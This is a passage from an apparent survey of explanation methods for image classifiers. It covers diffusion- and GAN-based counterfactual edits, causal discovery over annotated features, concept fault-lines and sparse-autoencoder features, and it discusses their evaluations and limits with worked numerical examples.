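A caption can describe an edit accurately and still name the wrong cause, so its explanation must be tested separately. *CAuSE* (2025) gives an example in which a model's explanation predicted that a certain change to an image would make the model classify it as non-offensive, but the label stayed the same when the researchers made the change. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this kind of check. One model extracts the visual feature cited in an explanation, an image editor alters that feature, and another model checks whether the new answer and explanation reflect the alteration.

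Zablocki and colleagues apply a similar test to their proposed rules. They first measure how closely each property is associated with the classifier's answer, as the share of uncertainty about the property that knowing the answer would remove. An image editor then adds the property to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it. The effect is the share of pictures in which adding the property produces the class, or removing it takes the class away. For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", the two measures gave very different results:

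| Property | Association with "old" | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 5.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.5% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 7.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 16.0% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 61.4% | 25.4% |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 65.6% | 28.9% |

Adding or removing neck wrinkles alone almost never changed the classifier's answer, although they would make a convincing explanation of why a face looks old. Glasses had by far the largest effect of these four single properties, despite having the weakest association. Zablocki and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data, where glasses and age are correlated. They infer from the low figures that the classifier doesn't rely much on any single property, and the results for combinations of properties support this.

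Another way to test a phrase is to measure its influence inside the classifier. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses a vision-language model to connect phrases with directions in the classifier's feature space, then measures how strongly each direction influences the prediction. This method doesn't need an image editor, but a small step in feature space may not correspond to any change that a real photograph could show.

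The dependence on an editor is a serious weakness, as the results on computer-generated scenes show. If a classifier had learned its rule perfectly and the editor made no mistakes, the true rule would have an effect of 100%. The true rules that the procedure found had effects between 24% and 72%. The lowest was for "metal object", which Zablocki and colleagues had trained one classifier to detect. The low figures for wrinkles could therefore mean that the classifier relies little on wrinkles, or that the editor draws them badly.

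## Edits kept realistic by a generative model

Zablocki and colleagues used an image editor to test explanations that were already in words. Other researchers build a generative model into the search for the edit itself. The search then has a third condition:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

M is the set of realistic images, which researchers call the data manifold. Nobody has a formula for M, so researchers approximate it with a generative model trained on similar photographs.

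Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, give a reason beyond appearance for keeping edits realistic. If an edit adds something that no real photograph contains, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier responded to the added thing itself or to the strangeness of the picture.

### An attack filtered through a diffusion model

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes each photograph x with random noise ε:

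x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the mixture is 0.95 times the photograph plus 0.32 times the noise. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. Removing the estimated noise a little at a time can turn even pure noise into a realistic picture.

The same network can clean up an existing picture. A program adds moderate noise to the picture, and the network removes it. The layout stays the same, but the network redraws the fine detail to look like that in its training photographs, which usually erases any faint adversarial pattern.

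Jeanneret and colleagues' method, ACE, uses this process as a filter in front of the classifier. If F(x′) is the filtered version of the edited picture, ACE looks for the x′ that minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where L is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program adds noise to the current picture and removes it again.
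2. The classifier scores the cleaned picture.
3. The program works out how each pixel of the picture before cleaning affects that score, by following the gradient back through the classifier and every denoising step.
4. A standard adversarial attack changes the picture accordingly.

After 50 rounds, the edit consists mostly of changes that the filter does not remove, such as raised corners of the mouth. Following the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of computation, so ACE uses only five steps.

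The filter also alters parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the classifier. It may redraw a person's hair when the target class is "smiling". A second stage therefore restores these parts. The program marks the pixels that changed most, widens the marked area slightly, and denoises the picture again. At each step, it replaces everything outside the marked area with an equally noisy copy of the query image. The finished picture is identical to the query image outside the marked area.

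The main difficulty with edits that depend on a robust classifier is that they cannot explain an accurate ordinary network. ACE can, because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It works well on faces. According to figures collected in *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), ACE changed a smile classifier's answer for 97.6% of pictures with L1 distance and 84.3% with L2. For edits between sorrel horses and zebras, the rates were 47% with L1 and 81% with L2. Turning a horse into a zebra requires stripes all over its body, which is a much larger change than adding a smile.

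### Single attributes that people can recognise

ACE produces a picture and a mask, and the viewer has to put the change into words. An earlier system, StylEx, breaks down what distinguishes two classes into attributes that people can try to name one by one.

StylEx uses a GAN, an image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Its generator, StyleGAN2, controls each picture through a long list of numbers called style coordinates, some of which change one visible thing, such as the size of a cat's pupils. The developers included the classifier in the generator's training. The generator received the classifier's output for each photograph and was penalised if the classifier scored its reconstruction differently from the original. This encourages the generator to represent the details that the classifier uses.

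The program then raises and lowers each coordinate on many images and records the average change in the target class's score. It discards coordinates that raise the score in both directions and keeps the one with the largest effect. It sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. This method changes one coordinate at a time on many images, so it is closer to the earlier test of beak colour than a single edited photograph is.

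The developers ran two user tests. In the first, participants saw two animations of the same attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed that attribute. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The comparison system used coordinates from a standard generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | StylEx | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% |
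| Perceived age | 98% | 85% |
| Cats and dogs | 93% | 65% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 92% | 91% |

On leaves, people recognised the comparison system's attributes almost as well, but changing those attributes had little effect on the classifier.

In the second test, other participants used one to four words to describe the most prominent change in images of faces and of cats and dogs. The developers assessed these answers only qualitatively and concluded that the attributes were coherent. This test is more relevant to naming than the first, but it provides weaker evidence. Asking for only the most prominent change also leaves out any subtler changes that came with it, which the classifier may have responded to.

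### What the newest methods change

More recent work has mostly used diffusion models and related generators, and has focused on making edits faster and confining them to a smaller area. ACE fixes its mask once, after the attack, whereas Guo and colleagues recalculate theirs at every denoising step, based on which pixels the classifier is most sensitive to at that point. Their method can edit only the most sensitive 5% of pixels for a smile, and the top 10% for most other tasks. It is over 30 times faster than DiME, an earlier diffusion method by Jeanneret's team, partly because it estimates the clean image in one step.

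*FiRe* describes a method that keeps the noise at one intermediate level. It refines the noisy picture up to 15 times and stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 85%. Of the steps in these methods, stopping early comes closest to searching for the smallest sufficient change. On smile edits, early stopping reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 1.42 to 1.22 without reducing the share of edits that succeeded.

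Other methods edit a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this and weakens the classifier's influence where it conflicts with the generator's. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses large pretrained generators, so it doesn't need a new generator for each collection of images and can edit pictures up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

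*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) pairs images of one class with similar-looking images of another and trains a network to move from the first to the second in small steps. An additional penalty encourages changes that make the classifier predict the target class. The trained network then converts new images without a separate search for each one, and preserves features such as the slant of a handwritten digit.

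| Work | Images | What the evaluation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Faces, street scenes, pairs of similar animals | Realism, closeness, change of class, number of attributes changed |
| *FiRe* | Faces, chest X-rays | Realism, closeness, change of class, number of attributes changed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Faces, pairs of similar animals | Realism, closeness, change of class, number of attributes changed |
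| Sevellec and colleagues | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 | Realism, change of class, speed |
| Zeid and Bender | Natural and medical images | Realism, change of class, sparsity, variety |

None of these evaluations tests whether an edit names a feature that the classifier uses. The usual measure of realism, FID, compares the overall statistics of the edited pictures with those of real ones. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that it flatters methods that leave most pixels alone, because the edited pictures then largely consist of the originals. They prefer to compare edits of one half of the collection with untouched pictures from the other half. On high-resolution smile edits, ACE's score rises from 3.2 to 20.2 under this version, where lower is better. (Some of the increase probably comes from comparing smaller sets of different people.)

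The count of changed attributes comes closest to testing whether an edit names a human-meaningful feature. A separate network, trained on CelebA's 40 labels, predicts which of those attributes differ between the original and the edit. But the count would be the same whether an edit opened the mouth or added earrings, and it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to either change. A companion measure compares the changes with how attributes vary together in the training photographs. It can give an edit a worse score for changing one attribute without the others that usually accompany it, even though a test of naming requires isolating an attribute.

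The most common task, adding or removing a smile, is also easy in this respect. The class is already a visible property with a familiar name, so a developer who sees the mouth change learns little about the classifier beyond what was clear from the label "smiling". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that current methods generally lack ground-truth annotations for their explanations, which makes the explanations hard to check causally.

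### How a realistic edit can mislead

A realistic edit may show what the generator has learned instead of what the classifier uses. In CelebA, blond hair correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Even if a classifier responds only to hair color, a generator trained on these faces may also remove the makeup and make the face more masculine when it darkens the hair.

Zeng and colleagues' method makes the generator's influence unusually easy to measure. At each step, the generator proposes a direction v that leads towards a natural picture, and the classifier's gradient gives a direction u that leads towards the target class. When the two conflict, the program splits u into a part that opposes v and a part at right angles to it, and reduces only the opposing part. The reduction is

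β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

where cos(u, v) is −1 for directly opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose v is (1, 0) and u is (−0.3, 1). The cosine is about −0.29, so β is about 0.57, and the program shrinks the opposing part from −0.3 to about −0.13. The classifier's push in the other direction remains 1.

In the experiments, the method kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part. For smile edits, removing all of it reduced the rate of successful edits from 99.6% to 95.6%, and keeping all of it raised the number of changed attributes from 1.30 to 2.16. The compromise gives better pictures, but the experiments don't show what the discarded part contained. Some of it was probably adversarial noise, but it could also have included features that raise the classifier's score and rarely appear in natural faces, which a developer would want to know about.

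Sevellec and colleagues' approach gives the training images even more influence. The network mostly learns how similar members of two classes differ, and the classifier influences what it learns only by sorting the training images and through the additional penalty. If a classifier recognised one kind of animal by a small mark in the corner of the photograph, the network might still learn to redraw the animal.

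Bender and colleagues argue that the classifier's score fluctuates erratically even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change is then likely to find one of these local fluctuations, because crossing the decision boundary there takes a smaller edit than changing what the classifier generally responds to.

Suppose a classifier's score is x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), where x measures how dark someone's hair is. The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the score closely tracks hair darkness. But its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. A program that follows the slope may lighten the hair when it should darken it, or get stuck between two ripples. If the image starts close to the decision boundary, a ripple alone may carry it across.

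### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues designed their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) to deal with such ripples. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier but with a score that varies more smoothly. The surrogate is trained with softened labels on ordinary pictures, blends of two pictures and adversarially altered pictures, and its units respond gradually instead of switching abruptly. SCE follows the surrogate's gradient through a diffusion model, but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

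SCE is designed to change few meaningful features rather than to make the shortest edit. Its sparsity score is calculated from the changes in a list of known features, by dividing the average of the other changes by the largest one and subtracting the result from 1. If four features change by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the score is about 0.92. If all four change by 0.2, the edit is shorter by L2 distance, but the score is 0. SCE has no list of features during the search, so it encourages sparsity by penalising L1 distance and restoring little-changed regions after every step, whereas ACE restores them only at the end.

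SCE also produces more than one edit. After the first, it locks the regions and directions that have already changed, so the next edit must change the answer in a different way. If the first edit removed a bow tie, for example, the second must leave the bow tie in place and might remove a hat instead. Most other methods only restart the search with different random noise, which often produces the same edit.

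The most informative tests used images for which the researchers knew the right answer. In one artificial collection, Square, each image shows a plain square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training images the background's brightness usually matches it. The background is larger and easier to learn, so the classifier relies on the background instead. An edit that is faithful to the classifier should therefore change the background.

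| Method | Changed the answer | Of these, also changed a second network's answer | Changed the dominant cue (ideal: 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7 | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0 | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4 | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9 | 93.4% |

The second network is a separately trained copy of the classifier, so this column provides the kind of check for quirks that Crawford and colleagues' results suggested. The next column compares how often the edits mainly changed the cue the classifier relies on with how often the classifier follows that cue. Gain measures whether the edits help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the true rule uses the edits to correct the training data, and gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining then removes. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the gain is 75%.

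SCE did far better than the others here, but it needed the smoothing, without which only 2% of the edits changed the classifier's answer. The enforced variety mattered much less for repair, since the gain was still 89.9% without it. This makes sense for a classifier with one dominant flaw, which a single kind of edit can reveal.

In a second test, the researchers added an imitation copyright tag to the corner of CelebA photographs, mostly of smiling people. SCE achieved a gain of 69.6%, compared with 37.8% for ACE, although FastDiME (a faster version of DiME) scored slightly higher for changing the dominant cue. On smile pictures without the tag, ACE was better on several measures. It changed the classifier's answer for 99% of the pictures, compared with 81% for SCE, and more of its changes carried over to the second network.

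SCE's variety was still useful there. SCE found two ways to stop the classifier from detecting a smile. One covered the smile with heavy makeup, and the other outlined the face in black and left the smile alone. Both are easy to describe, but the black outline is an odd thing for a smile classifier to respond to. It could be a real weakness of the classifier or a pattern that happens to fool it.

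### A second look at the same tests

In the later paper *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on Square with four random seeds. SCE's gain was again about 91%, but DiME's was 69% and FastDiME's 66%. They averaged accuracy over groups of images this time, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, the large changes suggest that the rival methods' earlier poor results depended heavily on the set-up.

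The new results also show that gain is only a rough measure of an explanation's quality. DiME produced an edit that changed both the classifier's answer and the second network's answer for only 8% of the pictures. A few good examples are apparently enough to repair a simple classifier, even if the method fails on most pictures.

On faces, Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that SCE often added masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. SCE still scored well because these edits changed the second network's answer. The check only detects quirks specific to one network. A pattern that fools every network trained on the same pictures will pass, and may also mislead the network that measures which features changed. The researchers therefore published sixteen randomly chosen faces with every edit each method made, including the failures. This seems a sensible precaution for any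 method in this field, since readers can check the edits by eye.

### When a classifier relies on two cues

Their own method, DiDAE, changes one property at a time. It starts from CLIP, a widely used network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers, z. For faces, the researchers used CelebA's labels to find a direction in this list for each attribute, with all the directions at right angles to one another. An edit moves the photograph along a single direction v:

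z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

Here c is the photograph's current position along v, and c′ is the highest or lowest position found in a set of real photographs. A diffusion model then generates the image that corresponds to z′, using a saved noise pattern to preserve the original's pose and layout.

DiDAE can calculate the step that would just reach the decision boundary, but it deliberately goes further, as far as the real photographs extend, so that people can see what changed. Because it does not use gradient search, DiDAE produced about 48 edits per second on Square, while SCE took about 50 seconds per edit.

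The researchers applied DiDAE to a hair-colour classifier that they had deliberately biased. In 98% of its training pictures, the person's sex predicted whether the label was "blond", and the classifier learned to use both hair colour and sex. DiDAE's edits nearly always changed the hair or the sex as intended, and the results looked like ordinary photographs. But after an edit to one cue, the other still matched the original class, and the researchers described whether the classifier's answer changed as "close to a coin toss".

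This is an observation about one classifier, made alongside the sixteen sample faces, not a measured rate of 50%. In the nearest overall measurement, with two attempts at each picture, DiDAE produced an edit that changed the answers of both the classifier and the second network for 58.9% of the pictures, compared with 96.5% for SCE.

A simple model shows why this happens. Let h stand for hair and s for sex, each ranging from −1 to 1, and suppose the classifier labels an image "blond" when h + s is above zero. A blond woman has h = 1 and s = 1, so her score is 2. Darkening her hair completely brings the score to 0, which is on the boundary, so a small difference in lighting or makeup can determine the label. Changing only her sex also brings the score to 0, while changing both brings it to −2 and reliably changes the label.

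In this model, the shortest move to the boundary by L2 distance reduces both h and s to 0 and has length 1.41, while changing the hair alone takes a move of length 2. The result is a face of ambiguous sex with hair of an intermediate colour, and a viewer might not name either property with any confidence. By L1 distance, reaching the boundary takes a move of the same length whether the edit changes hair, sex or a blend of the two, so the generator's biases or the random starting point could determine which edit the viewer sees.

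When cues have unequal weights, the edit is clearer but the explanation is less complete. If the score is 1.2h + 0.8s, darkening the blond woman's hair lowers it to −0.4 and changes the answer, while changing her sex leaves it at 0.4. A sparse search would change only her hair and would not reveal that her sex contributes 40% of her original score. With three equally weighted cues, no single change is enough, since it only lowers the score from 3 to 1. StylEx's developers found a similar case with a diseased leaf, where three attributes had to be changed together to change the classifier's answer. Zablocki and colleagues' age classifier, which responded more to combinations of properties than to any one of them, may be another.

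One minimal edit therefore can't be relied on to name one feature, even with a perfect generator. An edit that changes the answer may show only the strongest of several cues, or a mixture of them. The classifier may also use a property even if editing it doesn't change the answer. In the first version of the model, for example, darkening the hair moves the score from 2 to 0, halfway to −2. Recording the change in score would reveal this, but counting changed answers might miss it. StylEx records scores, and averaging them over many pictures would also reduce the influence of any one starting point.

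Producing several edits helps only if each cue can change the classifier's answer without the other. SCE's locks work only for features in separate parts of the picture, according to Bender, Kunz and colleagues. Hair colour and sex overlap in a photograph of a face, so locking one may lock much of the other. DiDAE's directions can separate features that overlap in the picture, but for faces this separation came from people's labels.

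### Checking a long list of possible features

DiDAE can also search for cues that nobody has labelled. It takes 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder that earlier work had trained on CLIP. It first uses a simplified linear version of the classifier to select the directions that might matter, then edits real photographs along each one and runs the actual classifier on the results. An edit counts only if the classifier's answer changes and the picture, as measured by CLIP, moved in the intended direction.

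They tested this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, after arranging the training pictures so that a jet of water would be a shortcut. The water jet ranked first in the end. The linear version predicted 444 changed answers for it, of which 92 passed both checks. Ranking by the linear version alone would have made a direction that an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire" look important. It had the second-highest number of predicted changes, 309, but only 4 of its edits passed.

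The method found a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars, in which none had been planted. The labelling tool named it "tracks", and retraining the classifier to ignore it raised average accuracy across the groups of test images from 96.4% to 97.2%. The edits were more specific than the label. They changed the scene to a view straight down a receding line, often with no railway car in it, and the classifier classified the empty track as a freight car. Another direction, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car. A developer who trusted the labels would have known that these directions affected the classifier, but would have been wrong about what they were.

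## Starting from named features instead of pixels

With DiDAE, Bender and colleagues first found directions that changed a classifier's answer, then looked for words to describe them. Some of the words, such as "tracks" and "bin", were wrong. The reverse strategy is to start with a list of named features, such as wing colours, beak shapes and tail patterns, and then find which ones change the output. The resulting explanations use words people understand, but the classifier may use something that isn't on the list.

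### The case against pixels

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) agree with Browne and Swift that single pixels are the wrong units of explanation, and propose using features made up of many pixels. Highlighting a whole region doesn't show which feature matters, because wing shape and wing pattern, for example, are both on the wing.

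They also object that a feature can correlate with a classifier's answers without affecting them. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, for whom X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, although the correlation is the same in both directions.

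Sani and colleagues also criticise minimal edits for treating the input variables as independent, when the features of a bird or a lung seldom are. This objection matters more for the loan applicant, who usually can't raise her income without changing her job. Somebody testing a bird classifier wants to change the beak and leave everything else alone, even if no real bird looks like that. A better objection is that a minimal edit concerns only one photograph. Editing a picture of an oriole changes certain pixels, but the change usually doesn't give anyone a label to apply to other photographs.

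### The classifier's output as one more variable

Sani and colleagues want to know whether wing pattern, say, affects the output in general. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the photographs and record its answer for each one.
2. Collect annotations of named features for the same photographs.
3. Put the features and the classifier's answer into one table, with the answer as an extra column.
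4. Run FCI, an existing algorithm that infers a causal graph from the associations in a table.

FCI tests which columns are associated, and which associations disappear when other columns are held fixed. The only background knowledge that Sani and colleagues supply is that the classifier's answer can't cause anything in the photograph. Unlike simpler algorithms, FCI allows for causes that nobody recorded, so the graph can contain several kinds of link between a feature Z and the answer Ŷ:

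| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The feature is a cause of the answer |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | The feature is not a cause, but an unrecorded cause affects both |
| Z o→ Ŷ | The feature is a cause, or an unrecorded cause affects both, or both are true |
| None | No association remains once certain other features are held fixed |

Suppose a classifier distinguishes species A from species B by the beak alone. The annotators recorded wing colour and season, but neither species nor beak. There are 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of species and season. For species A, the wings are red in 90 of the summer photographs and 60 of the winter ones. For species B, they are red in 40 of the summer photographs and 10 of the winter ones. Whatever the season or wing colour, the classifier labels 90% of the species A birds and 10% of the species B birds as "A".

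Of the 200 red-winged birds, 150 belong to A and 50 to B, so the classifier answers "A" for 135 + 5 = 140 of them, or 70%. It answers "A" for 30% of the other 200 birds. Repainting the wings would not change the classifier's answers, even though these percentages make it look as though red wings push it towards A. Wing colour correlates with the answers only because both depend on the species.

FCI can discover this from the table because the table includes the season. Wings are red in 65% of the summer photographs and 35% of the winter ones. If wing colour affected the answer, the classifier should answer "A" more often in summer, but it does so for exactly half the photographs in each season. FCI would therefore draw a double-headed arrow between wing colour and the answer. If the table also had a column for species, FCI would find that wing colour makes no difference to the answer within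 either species, and would draw no link. With neither species nor season, it couldn't determine whether wing colour affects the answer, and would draw the ambiguous link.

This reasoning holds only if effects don't cancel out. If summer light pushed the classifier towards B exactly as strongly as red wings pushed it towards A, the table would look the same and FCI's output would be wrong.

### Shapes, birds and chest X-rays

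Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 artificial pictures containing bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but rectangles were more common in pictures that contained circles or horizontal bars. A network trained on these pictures classified 81% of another 2,000 correctly. The researchers then left circles out of the annotations to simulate an incomplete vocabulary. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's answer, and connected rectangles to the answer with a double-headed arrow. The arrow is useful because it shows that the vocabulary lacks a relevant feature, but it doesn't identify that feature as circles.

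For the bird experiment, they sorted part of the CUB collection into nine broad groups, such as sparrows, and trained a classifier that got 86.6% of the test photographs right. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape and wing pattern came out most often, followed by tail shape, and all three are sensible ways to tell groups of birds apart. But because the count includes possible causes, an unrecorded cause could be responsible for some of the results.

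The chest X-ray experiment used 120 images of patients with pneumonia and 119 controls, with seven findings taken from the radiologists' written reports. The classifier was right about 75% of the time. Across 100 resampled versions of the data, the most stable possible causes of its answer were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, since all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

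The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose controls whose reports listed no findings, so all seven findings are absent from every control. Any finding that is common among the patients will therefore be associated with the answers of any classifier that does better than chance, whatever that classifier responds to. FCI is designed to separate this kind of association from causation, but 239 images are little data for that. The researchers say that they have no expertise in lungs or birds, and that a proper check would alter the images, for example by adding a realistic effusion and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

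Annotation also takes a lot of work. CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million entries. The X-ray collection has 108,948 images, but a radiologist had marked pneumonia in only the 120 that the experiment used. Having more attributes can also make some combinations too rare for the statistical tests. Sani and colleagues merged the 312 attributes into 26, and put grey, black and brown into a single category of dark colours. If a classifier relied on the difference between grey and brown, the merged table couldn't reveal it. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract the features automatically, but no available technique reliably produced features that people could understand.

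### Fault-lines

The causal graph describes a classifier's behaviour over a whole collection of images, without changing any of them. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) keeps the counterfactual form but replaces pixels with concepts. Its "fault-line" is a minimal set of concepts to add to or delete from an image so that the classifier gives the target class. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. A dog needs stripes to become a thylacine, a toad must lose its bumps to become a frog, and a goat must gain wool and lose its beard and horns to become a sheep.

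Vandenhende and colleagues chose a region first and attached an attribute to it afterwards. In a fault-line, the concepts are the things that the search changes. The program obtains them in several steps:

1. It finds the patches of the training images that most affect the class scores, using the last grid of feature maps in VGG-16.
2. It sorts these patches into clusters with similar features, and treats each cluster as a concept.
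3. For each concept, it finds a direction in feature space that separates the cluster's patches from random ones. It then measures how quickly each class's score rises along that direction.
4. It searches for a few concepts whose removal or addition changes the answer, with an L1 penalty to keep the number small.

Each concept is a set of example patches, and a person still has to look at the set and name it, for example "stripes". The researchers obtained 57 concepts for 80 ImageNet classes. They removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to do it.

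Akula and colleagues change the numbers in the feature maps and don't try to produce a realistic image. So the explanation "add wool" means that adding the wool direction to the goat's features changes the answer. This doesn't show whether a photograph of a woolly goat would also change it, and the same limit applies to the feature map cells that Goyal and colleagues copied.

*CX-ToM* also chooses the target class for the user, based on an estimate of what the user already understands about the classifier. If the classifier labels a picture "woman" and the user doubts that it can recognise people at all, the program contrasts "woman" with "deer". If the user doubts only that it can tell women from men, the contrast is with "man".

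*Meaningfully debugging model mistakes using conceptual counterfactual explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses concepts to explain a classifier's errors. For example, a classifier might misidentify a zebra because its stripes are faint.

### A generator with a layer of named concepts

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) present C-VCE, a method that does produce an edited picture. It adapts the concept bottleneck, an older design in which a network first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer on them. The researchers put a layer of concepts in the middle of a diffusion model and trained the model on CelebA's labelled faces to remove noise and predict attributes such as "smiling" at the same time.

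To edit a face, the program adds noise to a compressed version of the picture, switches a concept from 0 to 1, and removes the noise in steps. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the switched concept and once with the concepts it detects for itself. The program combines the estimates as

(1 + w) · (estimate with the switched concept) − w · (ordinary estimate)

If the two estimates for a value are 0.5 and 0.4, and w is 3, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. The formula exaggerates the difference the concept makes. A mask limits the change to regions to which a classifier's score is sensitive, and the program steers the rest of the image back towards the original.

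When adding smiles, C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less than L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method guided by an external classifier. C-VCE's edits changed a separate classifier's prediction in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE.

C-VCE mostly replaces the classifier with an explainable one instead of explaining an existing classifier. The user picks the concept, and the generator draws it the way it learned from CelebA. An external classifier supplies the success rate and, in the researchers' diagram of the method, the mask, but it doesn't affect which concept changes. Suppose a developer has a smile classifier that relies on a watermark. C-VCE would still draw a smile. If the classifier's answer then stayed the same, the developer would know something was wrong but learn nothing about the watermark.

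Like other smile edits, switching on "smiling" to get the answer "smiling" explains little. A full concept bottleneck has a second stage that could, for example, predict "young" from hair colour and wrinkles, and changing one of those concepts would be informative. The C-VCE experiments only change single attributes and don't include such a stage.

Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. L-DVCE's edits changed the separate classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases, though the beards looked pasted on. C-VCE's edits changed it in only 1.3%, because they left the faces largely as they were. The researchers count this in C-VCE's favour because it is consistent with the training data, but it is a serious limitation for testing a classifier. Beards and sex almost always go together in CelebA, so a developer who wants to know which of them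 the classifier uses needs pictures that separate the two, such as bearded women, and C-VCE rarely produces these.

### Nameable directions inside vision models

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to get a vocabulary without asking people to write one. They look for it inside the network, which is the first of the two options that Browne and Swift left open. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied them to CLIP's vision network, which divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers x for each patch. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

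f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in f. The penalty makes most entries zero for any one patch, so each entry tends to respond to something that appears only occasionally, such as blue plumage. Each entry has its own column in W₂, which is a direction in the network's original space. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as there are numbers in x.

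To test a feature, they encode x, change one entry of f, and decode the result. They then add back the original rebuilding error, x − x̂, and run the rest of the network on the sum. Because the error is added back, x changes only by the change in the entry times that entry's column. For example, lowering an entry from 3 to 0 changes x by −3 times the column.

In Stevens and colleagues' bird example, CLIP labeled a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the wing and found a feature that was most active on blue feathers in other photographs. When they suppressed it, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The example comes close to Browne and Swift's imaginary hubcap neuron, though this one uses a real network and gives a sensible result. But the researchers found such features by manual exploration, and they present examples without counting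 how often suppression has the expected effect.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets one feature of an aircraft classifier to zero, either in the cell where it is strongest or in all 49 cells, and checks whether the predicted class changes. It includes two useful controls, repeating the test with a random feature and encoding and decoding the classifier's internal numbers without suppressing anything. If suppressing a random feature had the same effect as suppressing one called "engine", the name would not help explain that effect.

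The features still need names. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one that activates mostly for gull-like species, which is closer to a family of birds than to a field mark. Another responds to a head-and-throat pattern that several species share, such as a white throat with a darker area around the eye, and this does resemble a field mark. For language models, another model can label a feature by summarising the texts that activate it most, but according to *Beyond Interpretability*, vision had no equivalent process.

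*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the images that activate a feature most strongly may not be enough to name it. Two features can activate on nearly identical images and regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell them apart, the researchers raise or lower one feature and use a decoder to turn the altered numbers back into a picture.

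They measured how well different kinds of evidence convey what a feature is. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of a feature and two similar photographs, and had to predict which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results for two bird collections, using features from the vision network DINOv3, were:

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB |
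|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| The same, with altered pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| The same, with altered pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% |

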